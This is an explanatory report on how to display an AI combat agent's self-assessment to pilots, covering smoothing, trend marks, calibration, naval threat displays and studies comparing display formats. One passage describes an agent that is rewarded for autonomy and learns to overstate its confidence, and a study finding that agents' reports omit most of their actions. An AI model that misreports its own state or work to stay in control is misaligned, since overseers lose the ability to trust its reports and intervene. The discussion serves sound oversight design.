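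The display shows sudden changes with less delay than slow ones. If the score dropped instantly from 0.65 to 0.10, the one-second filter would show D after 0.8 seconds. To show slow declines sooner, a designer can place the margin on one side of the threshold, so that the letter changes to D at 0.40 and back to N at 0.50. The gap that prevents flicker is still 0.10, but D now appears at 3.5 seconds. D also stays on longer during a recovery, which seems acceptable if a late warning is more dangerous than a late all-clear. Taylor gives no time constant or margin for the TrustMATE prototype, so the delay its pilots experienced is unknown.

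### The trend mark

A trend mark can warn the pilot before the letter changes. The software fits a straight line to the scores from a recent period, the *window*, and takes its slope:

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ and sᵢ are the time and value of each score, and t̄ and s̄ are their averages over the window. The calculation should use the raw scores because fitting a line already averages out much of the random error, and smoothing the scores first would add a second delay.

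Suppose a downward arrow appears when the measured slope is steeper than −0.05 per second. In the example, the true slope is −0.1 per second, and the measured slope reaches −0.05 when the fall fills half of the window. With a four-second window, the arrow appears at 2.0 seconds, two seconds before the D. With a ten-second window, it appears at 5.0 seconds, after the D and too late to serve as an early warning.

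A shorter window shows a trend sooner but produces more false arrows. If each raw score has a typical random error of 0.1, a two-second window would show the arrow after the score had fallen for 1 second, but it would also show a false downward arrow about 8% of the time when the score was steady. A four-second window would show almost no false arrows. The pilot needs to know which window the display uses, because the same fight can produce an arrow with one window but not with another.

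A further problem is that the score can't fall below 0, so the arrow disappears once the score gets there. A pilot could see a D with no arrow and conclude that the position had stabilised, when the AI was about to lose.

Computing the trend as a slope from recorded scores avoids asking the agent to judge separately whether things are getting better or worse, which models can misjudge. In the household benchmark by Yang and colleagues, models often reported progress when nothing had changed. After a false report of progress, their forecasts of the final result became less accurate and their confidence rose without good reason. Any errors in the recorded scores would still affect the slope.

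### Does "75" mean 75%?

Displayed probabilities are *calibrated* if events shown as 75% likely happen about 75% of the time. To test this, researchers sort past displays into bins, such as 70 to 80%, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of cases that ended in a win.

Suppose a display showed "75" in 40 separate fights and the AI won within the stated time in 22 of them, or 55%. If the 75 were accurate, we would expect about 30 wins. With only 40 fights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 69%, but even 69% is below 75%. The fights must be separate because a display that updates ten times a second can show "75" 40 times in four seconds, and all 40 readings would share one result.

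The *Brier score* combines many forecasts into one number. For each forecast, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and anything else as 0. It squares the differences and averages them, so lower is better. For the 40 fights, it is

[22 × (0.75 − 1)² + 18 × (0.75 − 0)²] / 40 = 0.29

A display that always showed 50 would score 0.25, so these forecasts were worse than no information. Always showing 55 would score slightly better, at 0.2475, and would be perfectly calibrated for these fights, but it wouldn't help an operator decide when to take over because it would never change. Now suppose 20 of the 40 fights were in strong positions, of which the AI won 18, and 20 were in weak ones, of which it won 4. A display that showed 90 in the first group and 20 in the second would score 0.125. This display and the constant 55 are both perfectly calibrated,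 but this one has a better Brier score because it separates strong positions from weak ones.

Israelsen and colleagues point out that an agent can have a good Brier score and still perform poorly. An AI that loses nearly every fight will score very well if it correctly predicts those losses.

### Why the number can fall while the position improves

Even a perfectly calibrated win estimate can move in the opposite direction from the O/N/D indicator. The chance of winning within 30 seconds is the chance of winning at all, multiplied by the share of those wins that would come within 30 seconds. An AI can raise the first and lower the second with one manoeuvre. In this invented case, the AI gives up a risky head-on shot and settles in 1,500 metres behind its opponent:

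| | Head-on pass | Behind the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Position score (−1 to +1) | 0 | +0.24 |
| Chance of winning eventually | 50% | 85% |
| Share of wins that come within 30 s | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of winning within 30 s | 35% | 17% |

The estimated chance of winning within 30 seconds can halve even when the AI has made an excellent decision. Javorsek describes air combat as a problem with two time scales, the immediate choice of tactic and its long-term effect, and a 30-second window falls between them and suits neither well. A display could make the AI's choice clear by also showing the chance of *losing* within 30 seconds. If that fell from 35% to 2%, the pilot would see that the AI had given up a risky attempt at a quick win for a safer fight.

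### Self-assessment or outside assessor?

An agent can report on its own plan and sensors, but if it misjudges the fight, its report will be wrong too. Israelsen and colleagues compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice. Their framework offers a partial defence, because a surprise index that keeps showing a mismatch is a reason to doubt the outcome score too. The index can expose a bad model only when observations contradict that model. The framework largely assumes accurate perception, so a sensor that supplies plausible but false positions could leave every indicator high.

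An agent's self-assessment can also be inaccurate because the agent benefits from a favourable report. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers an agent that states its confidence before acting, may act only if that confidence is high enough, and receives more reward the more it acts on its own. The paper proves that such a system cannot combine the best task performance, calibrated reports and full autonomy. A dogfighting AI would fit this description if its training penalised takeovers and pilots used its O/N/D indicator to decide when to take over. It could then learn to show O too often. Developers can avoid this incentive by training the assessment separately, against recorded results, and not rewarding the agent for staying in control.

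According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), autonomous agents' written reports on their own work mentioned only about 9% of the actions they had taken. The reports were no thinner when the work had departed from the plan, so a reader couldn't treat a thin report as a warning. A numerical score updated during a fight is a different kind of report, but it has the same limit if nobody can trace it back to the events behind it.

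An outside assessor has no reward that could bias its assessment, and it can learn from results the agent never used. But its independence depends on its inputs. If it looks up similar fights using the agent's estimate of the opponent's position, a tracking error will lead it to the wrong fights, and both assessments will be wrong. Agreement between them would be stronger evidence that they are right if the assessor used a separate sensor or position data from another aircraft.

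When the AI and the assessor disagree, averaging their estimates works poorly. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 90% and the assessor puts it at 20%, the average of 55% describes a roughly even fight, which neither predicts. The pilot would learn more from a mark showing that the two estimates conflict, which is a reason to look outside.

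## What did naval officers want from a display of computed threat and its history?

Taylor's slides cover pilots' opinions of the O/N/D indicator in a few lines. The US Navy documented what operators want from a computed assessment much more fully. Its researchers spent much of the 1990s asking ships' officers how a computer should present its assessment of an approaching aircraft, and by 2002 they had proposed a display that plots this assessment over time.

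The Navy's computer computed threat, meaning how dangerous another aircraft was to the ship, rather than the position of an agent's own aircraft. The officers' problem was still much like the pilot's, because a computer had condensed many changing measurements into one assessment and they had to decide quickly whether to believe it.

### Two opposite mistakes

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the research to two disasters. In 1987 the commander of the USS *Stark* took an approaching aircraft to be harmless and did not fire on it, and it attacked the ship and killed members of the crew. In 1988 the commander of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an approaching aircraft that he took to be hostile. It was an Iranian airliner, and all 290 people on board died. A display that only made officers more suspicious might have helped the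 *Stark*, but it would have made mistakes like the *Vincennes* shootdown more likely.

A congressional investigation suggested that stress may have contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster. The Navy responded with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It focused on the two people who direct a ship's defence, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer.

In early simulations, even experienced officers lost track of what aircraft were doing. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists their typical errors. Officers mixed up the numbers that identify aircraft on the screen, such as 7003 and 7033. They misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of an aircraft for the whole simulation, whatever new information arrived.

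Forgetting the direction of change matters because current values often fit more than one explanation. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers generally consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet harmless and are more wary of one below 10,000 feet. Many aircraft fly between those altitudes, where altitude alone is weak evidence and a descent is more informative. But a trend can be ambiguous too. A low aircraft may slow down to get better targeting information or for an innocent reason.

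### The Navy's prototype

TADMUS produced a decision support system, a screen that officers could use alongside their normal consoles. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe its six modules:

- **Track summary** gave an aircraft's current speed, altitude, course and distance, and the computer's verdict of threat or non-threat.
- **Track history** plotted the aircraft's past movements, together with the area from which it could fire and the area that the ship's weapons could reach.
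- **Response manager** listed the planned actions, such as issuing a warning, and marked the earliest and latest point at which each would work.
- **Basis for Assessment** listed the evidence behind the computer's verdict.
- **Comparison to normal values** used coloured squares to show how well the aircraft's data matched those of threats and non-threats.
- **Track priority list and alerts** ranked all aircraft by urgency and reported new events.

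Most of these are *status displays*, which describe a situation and leave the decision to the operator. A *command display* tells the operator what to do. Hutchins and colleagues preferred status displays because an officer told to fire would first have to work out why. An O/N/D indicator is also a status display, whereas a message telling the pilot to take over would be a command display.

Track history was meant to reduce how much officers had to remember. In a later version, DSS-2, the module replayed an aircraft's movements each time an officer selected it, and an arrow beside the altitude showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending. DSS-2 also gave the age of each alert instead of the clock time, because officers wanted to know how old the information was.

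The Basis for Assessment tool addressed officers' habit of clinging to a first impression. It separately listed the facts that supported an assessment, the facts that counted against it, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might require assuming it carried a weapon. An officer who saw this assumption listed could send a friendly aircraft to check.

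These modules recorded the history of measurements such as altitude, but none plotted how the computer's own assessment had changed, which is what a trend mark on an O/N/D indicator would show. Evidence about the prototype therefore bears only indirectly on the value of showing an assessment's trend.

### What officers said about the pictures

For *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (1995), Rummel showed static pictures of the proposed windows to seven commanding officers and nine tactical action officers before the Navy tested the prototype. They rated a graph of past altitude as significantly more useful than a graph of past speed. One officer thought fine resolution wasn't crucial, because people would use the graph to look up trends.

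Several officers objected to plotting the history against time. They wanted distance from the ship on the horizontal axis, because weapons, tactics and the rules for opening fire all depend on distance. This surprised Rummel, since officers have to convert distances into times to decide when to act. They were so used to the conversion that it apparently took them little effort. DSS-2 later plotted altitude against distance.

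Most officers disliked blocks of text because they felt they had to read everything before they could tell what was important. They also wanted to be able to check the computer's reasoning. Rummel offered two versions of an evidence list, one complete and one that left out any fact common to all the explanations being considered. Of the 11 officers who compared them, 82% preferred the complete list, although a majority in so small a group could be due to chance. Some officers worried about too many alerts. They said existing systems produced up to ten a minute and people often switched them off.

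The officers agreed on little else, and hardly any two described using the complete system in the same way. Rummel sorted them into three loose groups. Some would examine the data first and form their own view. Others would start with the computer's recommendation and then look for evidence that supported it. The third group expected to use the system very little, mainly because it drew attention to one aircraft and away from the overall situation. Averaging the officers' preferences would hide these differences, and a display that suits the second group could irritate the first.

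### What happened in the simulator

Morrison and colleagues then tested the prototype with eight expert teams. Each team completed four simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, for a total of 32 runs. The missions involved many ambiguous aircraft and left little time. Teams had the prototype for two missions and only their normal consoles for the other two, and the researchers varied the order.

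At set points in each mission, the researchers asked the teams which aircraft or ships mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype identified significantly more of these early and midway through a mission. The difference disappeared by the end, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats.

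Teams with the prototype also exchanged sensor data by voice less often, and fewer of their clarifying questions were about speed, altitude or radar emissions. The proportion about where an aircraft was on the map stayed the same, which makes sense because the researchers had not linked the prototype to the map. Officers asked less about the information the prototype displayed, which suggests that they were using it. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to it 66% of the time.

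The experiment compared the whole prototype with no prototype, so it can't isolate the effect of track history or of the evidence list. The results don't include how many harmless aircraft were attacked, so they don't establish whether the prototype would make another *Vincennes* less likely. The paper credits the prototype with lowering workload but doesn't report measuring workload directly.

The officers liked the system, rating its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 on average. But the opinions Rummel had collected using pictures were a poor guide to what officers thought of two modules in the simulator. Rummel's officers had rated the comparison with normal values among the more useful windows and the evidence list among the less useful. In the simulator, officers neither liked the comparison module nor used it as intended, and the designers dropped it. The officers praised the evidence list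 for cases in which the data conflicted and they had time to read it. By then the designers had added the evidence against each verdict to the list, so using the system may not explain the whole change in opinion.

Enjoyment was also an unreliable guide to ease of use. In *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Decision Support System*, Schmorrow (1998) set three goals for DSS-2: people should complete 90% of their tasks, find the system at least somewhat easy to use, and be at least somewhat satisfied with it. DSS-2 met only the satisfaction goal, although all the participants said they enjoyed working with it.

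### How the computer rated a threat

Officers also complained that the prototype's method for rating threats was too simple, so the Navy sponsored a new series of studies on how experienced people judge threats. Liebhaber and Feher summarised the results in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002) and used them to design a rating algorithm and a display.

The studies identified 18 *cues*, or pieces of information that people use to judge an aircraft. Participants typically used only 6 to 13 of them. Six were critical, in this order:

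1. Origin, the country that the aircraft probably came from
2. The aircraft's response to an electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft
3. Intelligence reports
4. Altitude
5. Distance from a commercial air route
6. Radar emissions, which can reveal the type of aircraft

The other cues included speed, course, recent manoeuvres and whether the aircraft carried weapons. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early participants consulted it. These weights measure how people search for information, and a cue they consult early isn't necessarily the best predictor of an attack.

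Participants began with a guess about the type of aircraft, such as an airliner or a military jet. The guess brought with it a *template*, consisting of the relevant cues, the values to expect and a baseline threat rating. Liebhaber and Feher's model follows the same procedure:

1. It compares the six critical cues with the template. An airliner template might expect an altitude of at least 20,000 feet, so an aircraft at 10,000 feet would be a poorer fit.
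2. It moves the threat rating up or down from the baseline according to each value. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8.
3. If all six critical cues match the template, it stops.
4. If any of them doesn't match, it works through the template's remaining cues until the fit returns to 100% or no cues remain.

The result is a rating from 1 (low) to 7 (high). A single surprising value in a critical cue often changed a participant's rating. But the researchers found no evidence that participants ever abandoned a template when the data contradicted it. In about 36% of such cases, participants offered an explanation that made the odd value fit.

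The algorithm imitates this reasoning, so its ratings are familiar to officers, but it may also reproduce their mistakes. If it starts with the wrong template, it will compare every cue with the wrong expectations. Liebhaber and Feher did not study how people choose a template, so the model leaves out the step at which the *Stark* and *Vincennes* errors may have begun.

To test the algorithm, the researchers compared its ratings with those of 17 people with an average of 2.9 years' experience of air defence at sea. The correlation was 0.708, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none. The algorithm's ratings therefore accounted for about half of the variation in the human ones (0.708 squared is 0.50). Its performance fell within the range of differences among the experts, and it rated enemy aircraft significantly higher than friendly ones.

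The correlation is encouraging but imprecise. The reported significance level (p = 0.022) is consistent with a comparison of about ten aircraft, and with so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93. A correlation would also not reveal a constant error, since an algorithm that rated every aircraft two points too high would score just as well. Agreement with experts is a weaker standard than accuracy, and the comparison did not test whether highly rated aircraft went on to attack.

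### The display they proposed

When an officer selects an aircraft, Liebhaber and Feher's display, the Threat Window, opens beside it on the map. Its small form shows the aircraft's number, type and bearing, any earlier numbers the computer gave it, and a graph of its threat rating over time. The graph has seven horizontal lines to match the seven-point scale, but the only labels are High, Medium and Low.

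An officer can expand the window to see the reasons for the rating. The expanded window lists the cues from most to least important, with their current values in a central column. Bars to the left of the values mark cues that raise the threat rating, and bars to the right mark cues that lower it. Longer bars mean larger effects. In the published example, altitude and radar emissions both raise an aircraft's rating, but the altitude bar is longer. A separate list ranks all the aircraft from most to least threatening.

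Officers' comments shaped most of the display's design. They thought of threat as a fuzzy concept and said that a number would make it look more exact than it was. They considered three levels of threat enough and thought words might be less confusing than numbers. They preferred bars to columns of text and figures, and wanted the window close to the aircraft on the map so that they wouldn't have to look elsewhere. Liebhaber and Feher also cite experiments outside the Navy that support using graphics and words.

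The officers objected to numbers, such as 4.8, only for quantities that nobody can measure. They wanted exact values for quantities that sensors measure, such as a speed of 230 knots, and Liebhaber and Feher recommend displaying these values beside the bars. One of Rummel's commanding officers had similarly warned against reading too much data off a graph.

Officers also asked for a history of the rating after reviewing earlier versions of the window, which showed only its current value. In an invented example, an aircraft's cues other than speed give it a rating of 3.0. When it speeds up from 250 to 500 knots, its rating rises from 3.2 to 4.8. If the three labels divide the scale evenly, Medium covers 3 to 5, so the label stays the same while the line on the graph climbs by more than one and a half of the seven steps.

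Liebhaber and Feher suggest that a history may also help officers build a coherent explanation of what an aircraft is doing. But a coherent explanation can be wrong, and an officer who already suspects an aircraft might read a slight rise in its rating as confirmation. A sudden jump could instead prompt the officer to ask which cue had changed. The proposed window would make that question hard to answer, because its bars describe only the current rating and it has no history for individual cues.

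It is unknown which effect is stronger, because the researchers did not study threat history and left its details to future work. They also cite most of the officers' preferences as "personal communication, 2001", without giving the number of officers or the questions they answered. The comments are useful as design ideas from people who knew the job, but they can't show how many officers shared a preference or whether the preferred format led to better decisions.

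### From a ship to a cockpit

The most useful idea for an O/N/D indicator is to combine coarse labels with a more detailed history. A pilot could see the letter N beside a small graph of the smoothed score. The graph would take up more room than an arrow, but it would show whether a decline was recent and whether it was speeding up or levelling off.

A graph for a dogfight would need different content, because the opponent is dangerous throughout and its threat rating might stay High while the AI moved from defensive to offensive. Plotting history against distance, as the naval officers preferred, would also work badly. An aircraft approaching a ship usually gets steadily closer, but two fighters close in and separate repeatedly, so the line would double back over itself. Time is a better axis for a dogfight. The scale would have to be much shorter than the 12 minutes in the graphs that Rummel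 showed to officers, but nothing in the naval research indicates how short.

A pilot with a second task and a crowded helmet display also has less room and attention to spare than the officers, whose main job included watching aircraft. The Threat Window's two sizes suggest that the helmet could show the letter and its trend, while a cockpit screen shows the reasons for when the pilot has time to read them.

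The officers' dislike of numbers applies fully to SoarTech's win estimate until engineers test whether the estimate is calibrated. After that, the objection would be weaker than it is for a threat rating of 4.8, which can't be tested for calibration.

The evidence bars would be the hardest feature to copy. Liebhaber and Feher insist that the cues on the screen must be the ones the algorithm uses. This is easy for a written formula, because the designer can calculate how much the angles and the distance each contribute. For a learned agent, the supplier might only be able to estimate these contributions, and a wrong estimate would give the pilot false reasons for taking over or holding back.

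## How do words, numbers, bars and graphs compare, and do operators perform best with what they prefer?

Naval officers asked for graphs, bars and words, and pilots liked SoarTech's three-letter indicator. But people can like a display that leads them to worse decisions, so a designer also needs to know how well operators decide with each format.

*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022), a survey of research on trust, divides the ways an agent can report on itself into sentences, numbers and pictures. A cockpit designer needs finer categories because, for example, a coloured icon and a line graph are both pictures, but the graph takes up far more space and takes longer to read.

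| Format | Shows well | Hides | Space and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or icon | The category | How close the score is to the next category | One character, but the operator must know the code |
| Colour | Urgency, even among many symbols | Small differences | No extra space if it tints an existing symbol, but red distracts |
| Number | Exact values and small changes | Whether the value is good or bad | Two or three characters and a direct look |
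| Word | The meaning, without a code to learn | The size and speed of a change | A wide strip and time to read |
| Bar | Rough size compared with a limit or another bar | Past values | A narrow strip and a quick look |
| Arrow | The direction of change | The starting point and, usually, the speed | One character |
| Line graph | Whether a change is speeding up or levelling off | The cause of the change | The most space and the longest look |
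| Sound or touch | A sudden change, when the eyes are busy | Fine differences and history | No screen space, but it interrupts |

Designers can combine formats to cover some of these gaps. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), reproduces 13 principles of display design from a textbook by Christopher Wickens and colleagues. One is redundancy. A traffic light signals by both colour and position, so a driver who can't tell red from green can still read it. Another is that a moving part should move the way people imagine the quantity moving, which suggests that the pointer on an O/N/D indicator should rise as the AI's position improves.

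Another of the principles is to avoid symbols that look alike. The letters O and D are a poor pair by that standard because they have similar shapes but opposite meanings, and a pilot could confuse them on a small or blurred display. Giving each letter its own fixed position would reduce the risk.

Bars can show a forecast as well as a current value. Cha and colleagues describe a display for drone operators in which the height of a green bar shows remaining battery charge. If a drone won't have enough charge to reach its next waypoint, the bar extends below the zero line in red. The operator sees the shortfall without subtracting one number from another.

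### One reading in four formats

Suppose an AI in a dogfight scores its position from 0 to 100, labelled D below 40, N from 40 to 70 and O above 70. Over the last five seconds, the score has fallen steadily from 69 to 43. The table shows four ways to display this.

| Format | Display | What the pilot can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Letter and arrow | N ↓ | How close the score is to D, and how fast it is falling |
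| Words | Neutral, worsening for 5 seconds | How close the score is to D, and how fast it is falling |
| Numbers | 43 (−26 in 5 s) | Which category 43 belongs to, and whether the fall was steady |
| Letter and small graph | N ▆▅▅▄▄▃ | The exact score, and the boundary with D unless the designer marks it |

At this rate the score will cross into D in just over half a second, but a pilot who sees only "N ↓" can't tell that from a fall that has barely begun. If the score had instead dropped to 43 in the first second and then held steady for four, the numeric display would still show "43 (−26 in 5 s)", although the AI's position had stopped getting worse. Only the graph distinguishes this from a steady fall, but it takes the most room, and a pilot who just glances at it may learn no more than from the arrow.

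### Text against graphics

*Explanatory tool for decision support on data-fused panoramic cockpit displays* by Coxell, Shorter and colleagues (1995) is an early comparison from air combat. Some participants saw only each threat's type, speed and direction on a simulated cockpit display. Others also saw an explanation, in text, graphics or both, of where the hostile aircraft could use its missiles successfully. In one experiment, participants picked the most dangerous of three hostile aircraft. In another, they judged whether the explanation for a single aircraft was correct. The researchers developed the scenarios with Royal Air Force aircrew.

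Participants in a low-trust condition made fewer correct decisions than those in a high-trust condition, and their accuracy fell most when the explanation was text alone. Participants also failed to spot errors in the written explanations. This is probably because missile range is spatial, so a reader has to picture what the sentence describes before comparing it with the positions on the screen. A pilot checking an AI's assessment against the view outside would have to do the same.

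Participants who received explanations also remembered the hostile aircraft less well than those who saw only the basic display. They may have focused on the explanation, or relied on the screen instead of memorizing the details. Either would matter to a pilot who had to take over suddenly and fly without studying the display again.

Graphics also did slightly better than text in an air navigation study by Schmidt (2012), which Cha and colleagues review. The display showed whether an aircraft would miss its required arrival time, using either text or a box around the aircraft that turned blue for early and magenta for late.

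By contrast, staff in a hospital experiment made better decisions when they saw a baby's recent measurements as a written summary than as trend graphs. In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) gave medical scenarios to 40 staff from neonatal intensive care units, eight from each of five groups ranging from junior nurses to senior doctors.

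But experts had written the text summaries and already picked out what mattered, while staff with the graphs had to find it themselves among heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and other measurements. The experiment therefore compared interpreted with uninterpreted data as much as it compared text with graphs. An O/N/D indicator also interprets data, so it could have the same advantage over a screen of raw speeds and angles. The hospital result doesn't justify putting sentences in a helmet display, where a pilot has perhaps a second to read them.

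People also differ in how well they read graphs. In Febretti, Sousa and colleagues' *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, the format that worked best for nurses depended on their graph literacy. Fighter pilots probably vary less because they are trained to read instruments, but a format that suits them may not suit other operators.

### Icons, words and uncertainty

An assessment can be doubtful, and formats differ in how well they convey doubt. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz (2002) in which people had to decide whether an icon represented something hostile, shown as a skull and crossbones, or friendly, shown as a dove. The researchers showed the system's uncertainty in one of three ways:

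- a blurred icon
- a blurred icon with a probability
- a clear icon with a probability

People identified the objects better with the blurred icon alone than with either display that included a number. This result might not apply to a helmet display, where a pilot could mistake a deliberately blurred symbol for glare or a fault. Blurring would also make O and D even harder to tell apart.

Other studies in the same review found that people decided no better, and sometimes worse, with numerical probabilities than with words such as "likely", partly because people underestimate differences near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 55% changes the odds only from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, while a rise from 95% to 99% changes them from 19:1 to 99:1. In SoarTech's notation, "W30: 95" and "W30: 99" look nearly the same, but the chance of not winning is five times as high in the first. A designer who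 needs pilots to notice that difference could show the chance of not winning instead, as 5% or 1%.

The Army Research Laboratory tested icons in its Autonomous Squad Member project, which simulated a small robot accompanying infantry soldiers. The display had to convey the robot's status at a glance because soldiers under fire can't study a screen. In the first experiment, it had a panel of green, yellow and red status blocks beside a map. One group of participants saw only the robot's current status, a second also saw the conditions affecting its reasoning, and a third saw projections and uncertainty as well. The groups showed no major differences in situation awareness or workload. Trust was highest in the second group.

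The researchers then redesigned the display as a compact set of icons for the robot's current goal, its main reason for pursuing that goal, and the resources it expected to lose. Half-transparent squares marked losses that were possible but not certain. This time every participant used all the versions. Participants had better situation awareness and trusted the robot more when they saw all three kinds of icon than when they saw only the goal or only the goal and reason. These gains were no longer apparent when the researchers added the half-transparent squares. Workload did not change measurably.

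These experiments varied how much the icons conveyed. They support using a few icons for status, reasons and forecasts, but they don't show that icons work better than text, because no group saw the same content in words or numbers. The participants came from universities and used simplified screens.

A related project, IMPACT, suggests that uncertainty marks work better when people can see the reason for them. An agent recommended one of two plans for using uncrewed vehicles to protect a coastal base, and participants compared the plans. In three of eight trials, the other plan was better because of news the agent didn't have. In the first experiment, faded symbols marked uncertain predictions. Participants who saw the predictions and these marks chose no better than those who saw only the agent's reasoning.

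For the second experiment, the researchers put both plans on shared scales so that people could compare them. A hollow circle marked an uncertain value, and yellow text explained the cause, such as the unknown condition of a road. This time, participants performed better with the uncertainty information than without it. Because the circles and the text always appeared together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The text was practical in a planning task that allowed two minutes per decision, but a fighter pilot would rarely have time to read it.

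### Do a trend and a forecast improve on the current value?

NASA's Anna Trujillo studied this question for gauges that show the condition of aircraft systems, beginning with *Effects of Historical and Predictive Information on Ability of Transport Pilot* (1994). If oil pressure is drifting towards a dangerous level, a display can show that the change is abnormal, or how long the pressure will take to reach that level. *Pilot performance with predictive system status information* (Trujillo, 1997) reported that research had found pilots strongly preferred such predictions but had not demonstrated their benefits quantitatively. A later NASA study of where to put the predictions, *Predictive Information*, again noted that people like having them.

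Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) had pilots fly a simulator with a display that predicted the paths of their own aircraft and another they had to avoid. Adding layers of prediction improved the pilots' performance and lowered their reported workload, even though it made the display more complex.

A pilot avoiding a collision uses the prediction continuously to steer, while a pilot monitoring a slowly changing oil pressure may have minutes before any action is useful. For an operator watching an AI fly, the information helps only if it changes the decision to leave the AI in control or take over. An O/N/D trend also records the past rather than predicting the future path, so the collision result supports it only indirectly at best. McGuirl and Sarter's experiment with a graph of a system's confidence about aircraft icing is a closer match.

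*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) also uses line graphs, but it tests whether people judge an AI's advice better when they know the circumstances behind it. Online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should attempt a landing. Everyone saw six charts of the proposed descent, including speed against altitude and heating over time, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. Only some participants first saw information about dust storms, navigation satellites and the angle of entry. Each person made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their mind.

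The study had two phases with 90 participants each. The AI was always right in one phase. In the other, it was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather, which the participants didn't know.

With the perfect AI, people who had seen only the charts typically reached the right answer on their own in 60 to 85% of cases, compared with 80 to 95% for people who also knew the conditions. Both groups ended up agreeing with the AI about 90% of the time, so the final decisions alone would not have shown the difference. The difference mattered when the AI made mistakes, because people who had seen only the charts tended to follow its bad advice. People who also knew the conditions did so significantly less often, though still in about 40% of these cases. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

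The researchers asked some participants to also mark each chart "good", "bad" or "maybe". This tended to make the work more frustrating and did not significantly improve decisions, which suggests that reading the charts more carefully couldn't replace knowing about the weather.

An O/N/D indicator with a detailed graph could fail in the same way. If the AI hasn't detected a second opponent, its graph may show a smooth improvement, and studying the line won't reveal the mistake. A plain map of nearby aircraft from another sensor might reveal it. But Srivastava and colleagues set no time limit, and a pilot in a dogfight may not have time to read the map before deciding.

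### The display that pilots preferred

The clearest conflict between preference and performance comes from a helicopter simulator study at Delft University of Technology. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) asked eight pilots to fly to three points in turn, taking the shortest safe route around circular areas of bad weather. The pilots also had to predict whether their fuel would last. They averaged 1,500 flight hours, though this varied widely.

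Each pilot used three navigation displays:

- The **baseline display** showed the helicopter, the targets, the bad weather and the direct distance to each target.
- The **advisory display** added one recommended route, with the extra distance it would require.
- The **constraint-based display** shaded all the places where the pilot could safely make a single turn on the way to the target. Ellipses showed how many extra kilometres each turning point would add.

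The program behind the advisory and constraint-based displays considered only routes with at most one turn. The researchers exploited this limit in one of their two test situations. Two areas of bad weather lay between the helicopter and its target, and the shortest route took two turns to go through the gap between them, so the program suggested flying around both. In the other situation, a new area of bad weather appeared on the pilots' map, but the program ignored it and recommended a route straight through it. The shortest safe route was now on the opposite side from the recommended one.

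Each of the eight pilots faced both situations with each display, which gave 16 decisions per display. They chose the best route 14 times with the baseline display, 14 times with the constraint-based display and 6 times with the advisory display. For the gap alone, the counts were 8, 7 and 2 out of 8, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). When new weather appeared, four of the eight pilots still took the longer way round with the advisory display. That result is less certain, because the difference between displays missed the strict threshold that the researchers had set to allow for running several tests (p = 0.018 against a threshold of 0.01).

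No pilot followed the recommended route into bad weather. The pilots who went wrong noticed that the route was unsafe and then bent it around the new obstacle, when they should have looked for a route on the other side. One pilot asked during a run, "Why did I fly this way around?" Friesen and colleagues suggest that the displayed route served as a starting point even after the pilots knew it was wrong.

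The detours also affected fuel. When new weather appeared, three of seven pilots wrongly predicted with the advisory display that they had enough fuel for the next leg. One did so with the constraint-based display and none did with the baseline, but with so few cases, these differences could be due to chance. The researchers excluded an eighth pilot from everything except the route decisions because this pilot kept pushing the controls to their limits and made the simulated helicopter behave inconsistently.

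On the course without new weather, pilots using the advisory display never thought their fuel would last the whole course when it would not. They made that mistake four times with the baseline display and five times with the constraint-based one. An experiment without new weather might have made the advisory display look like the best of the three.

The pilots rated the advisory display highest overall, and well above the baseline display for help with planning a route. It kept its high rating when new weather appeared, while ratings of the baseline display tended to fall, even though pilots had made much better decisions with the baseline. The researchers had expected pilots to favour the constraint-based display in unusual situations, because much of its information remained correct.

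Friesen and colleagues offer several explanations. Flying a helicopter by hand is demanding, so pilots may have valued anything that reduced mental effort. Most didn't realise they had chosen a worse route, particularly when they missed the gap, so they had no reason to rate the display lower. Their ratings of their own situation awareness had the same weakness, since people can't report information they never noticed.

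The study also measured preference indirectly, by how far pilots agreed that they felt confident using each display. A pilot might feel confident with one display and still choose another for a real flight. Only seven pilots rated the displays, after little training, so the study can't establish how often preference and performance conflict. It also doesn't support showing more information in general, since the constraint-based display produced no better decisions than the baseline and pilots found it hard to learn.

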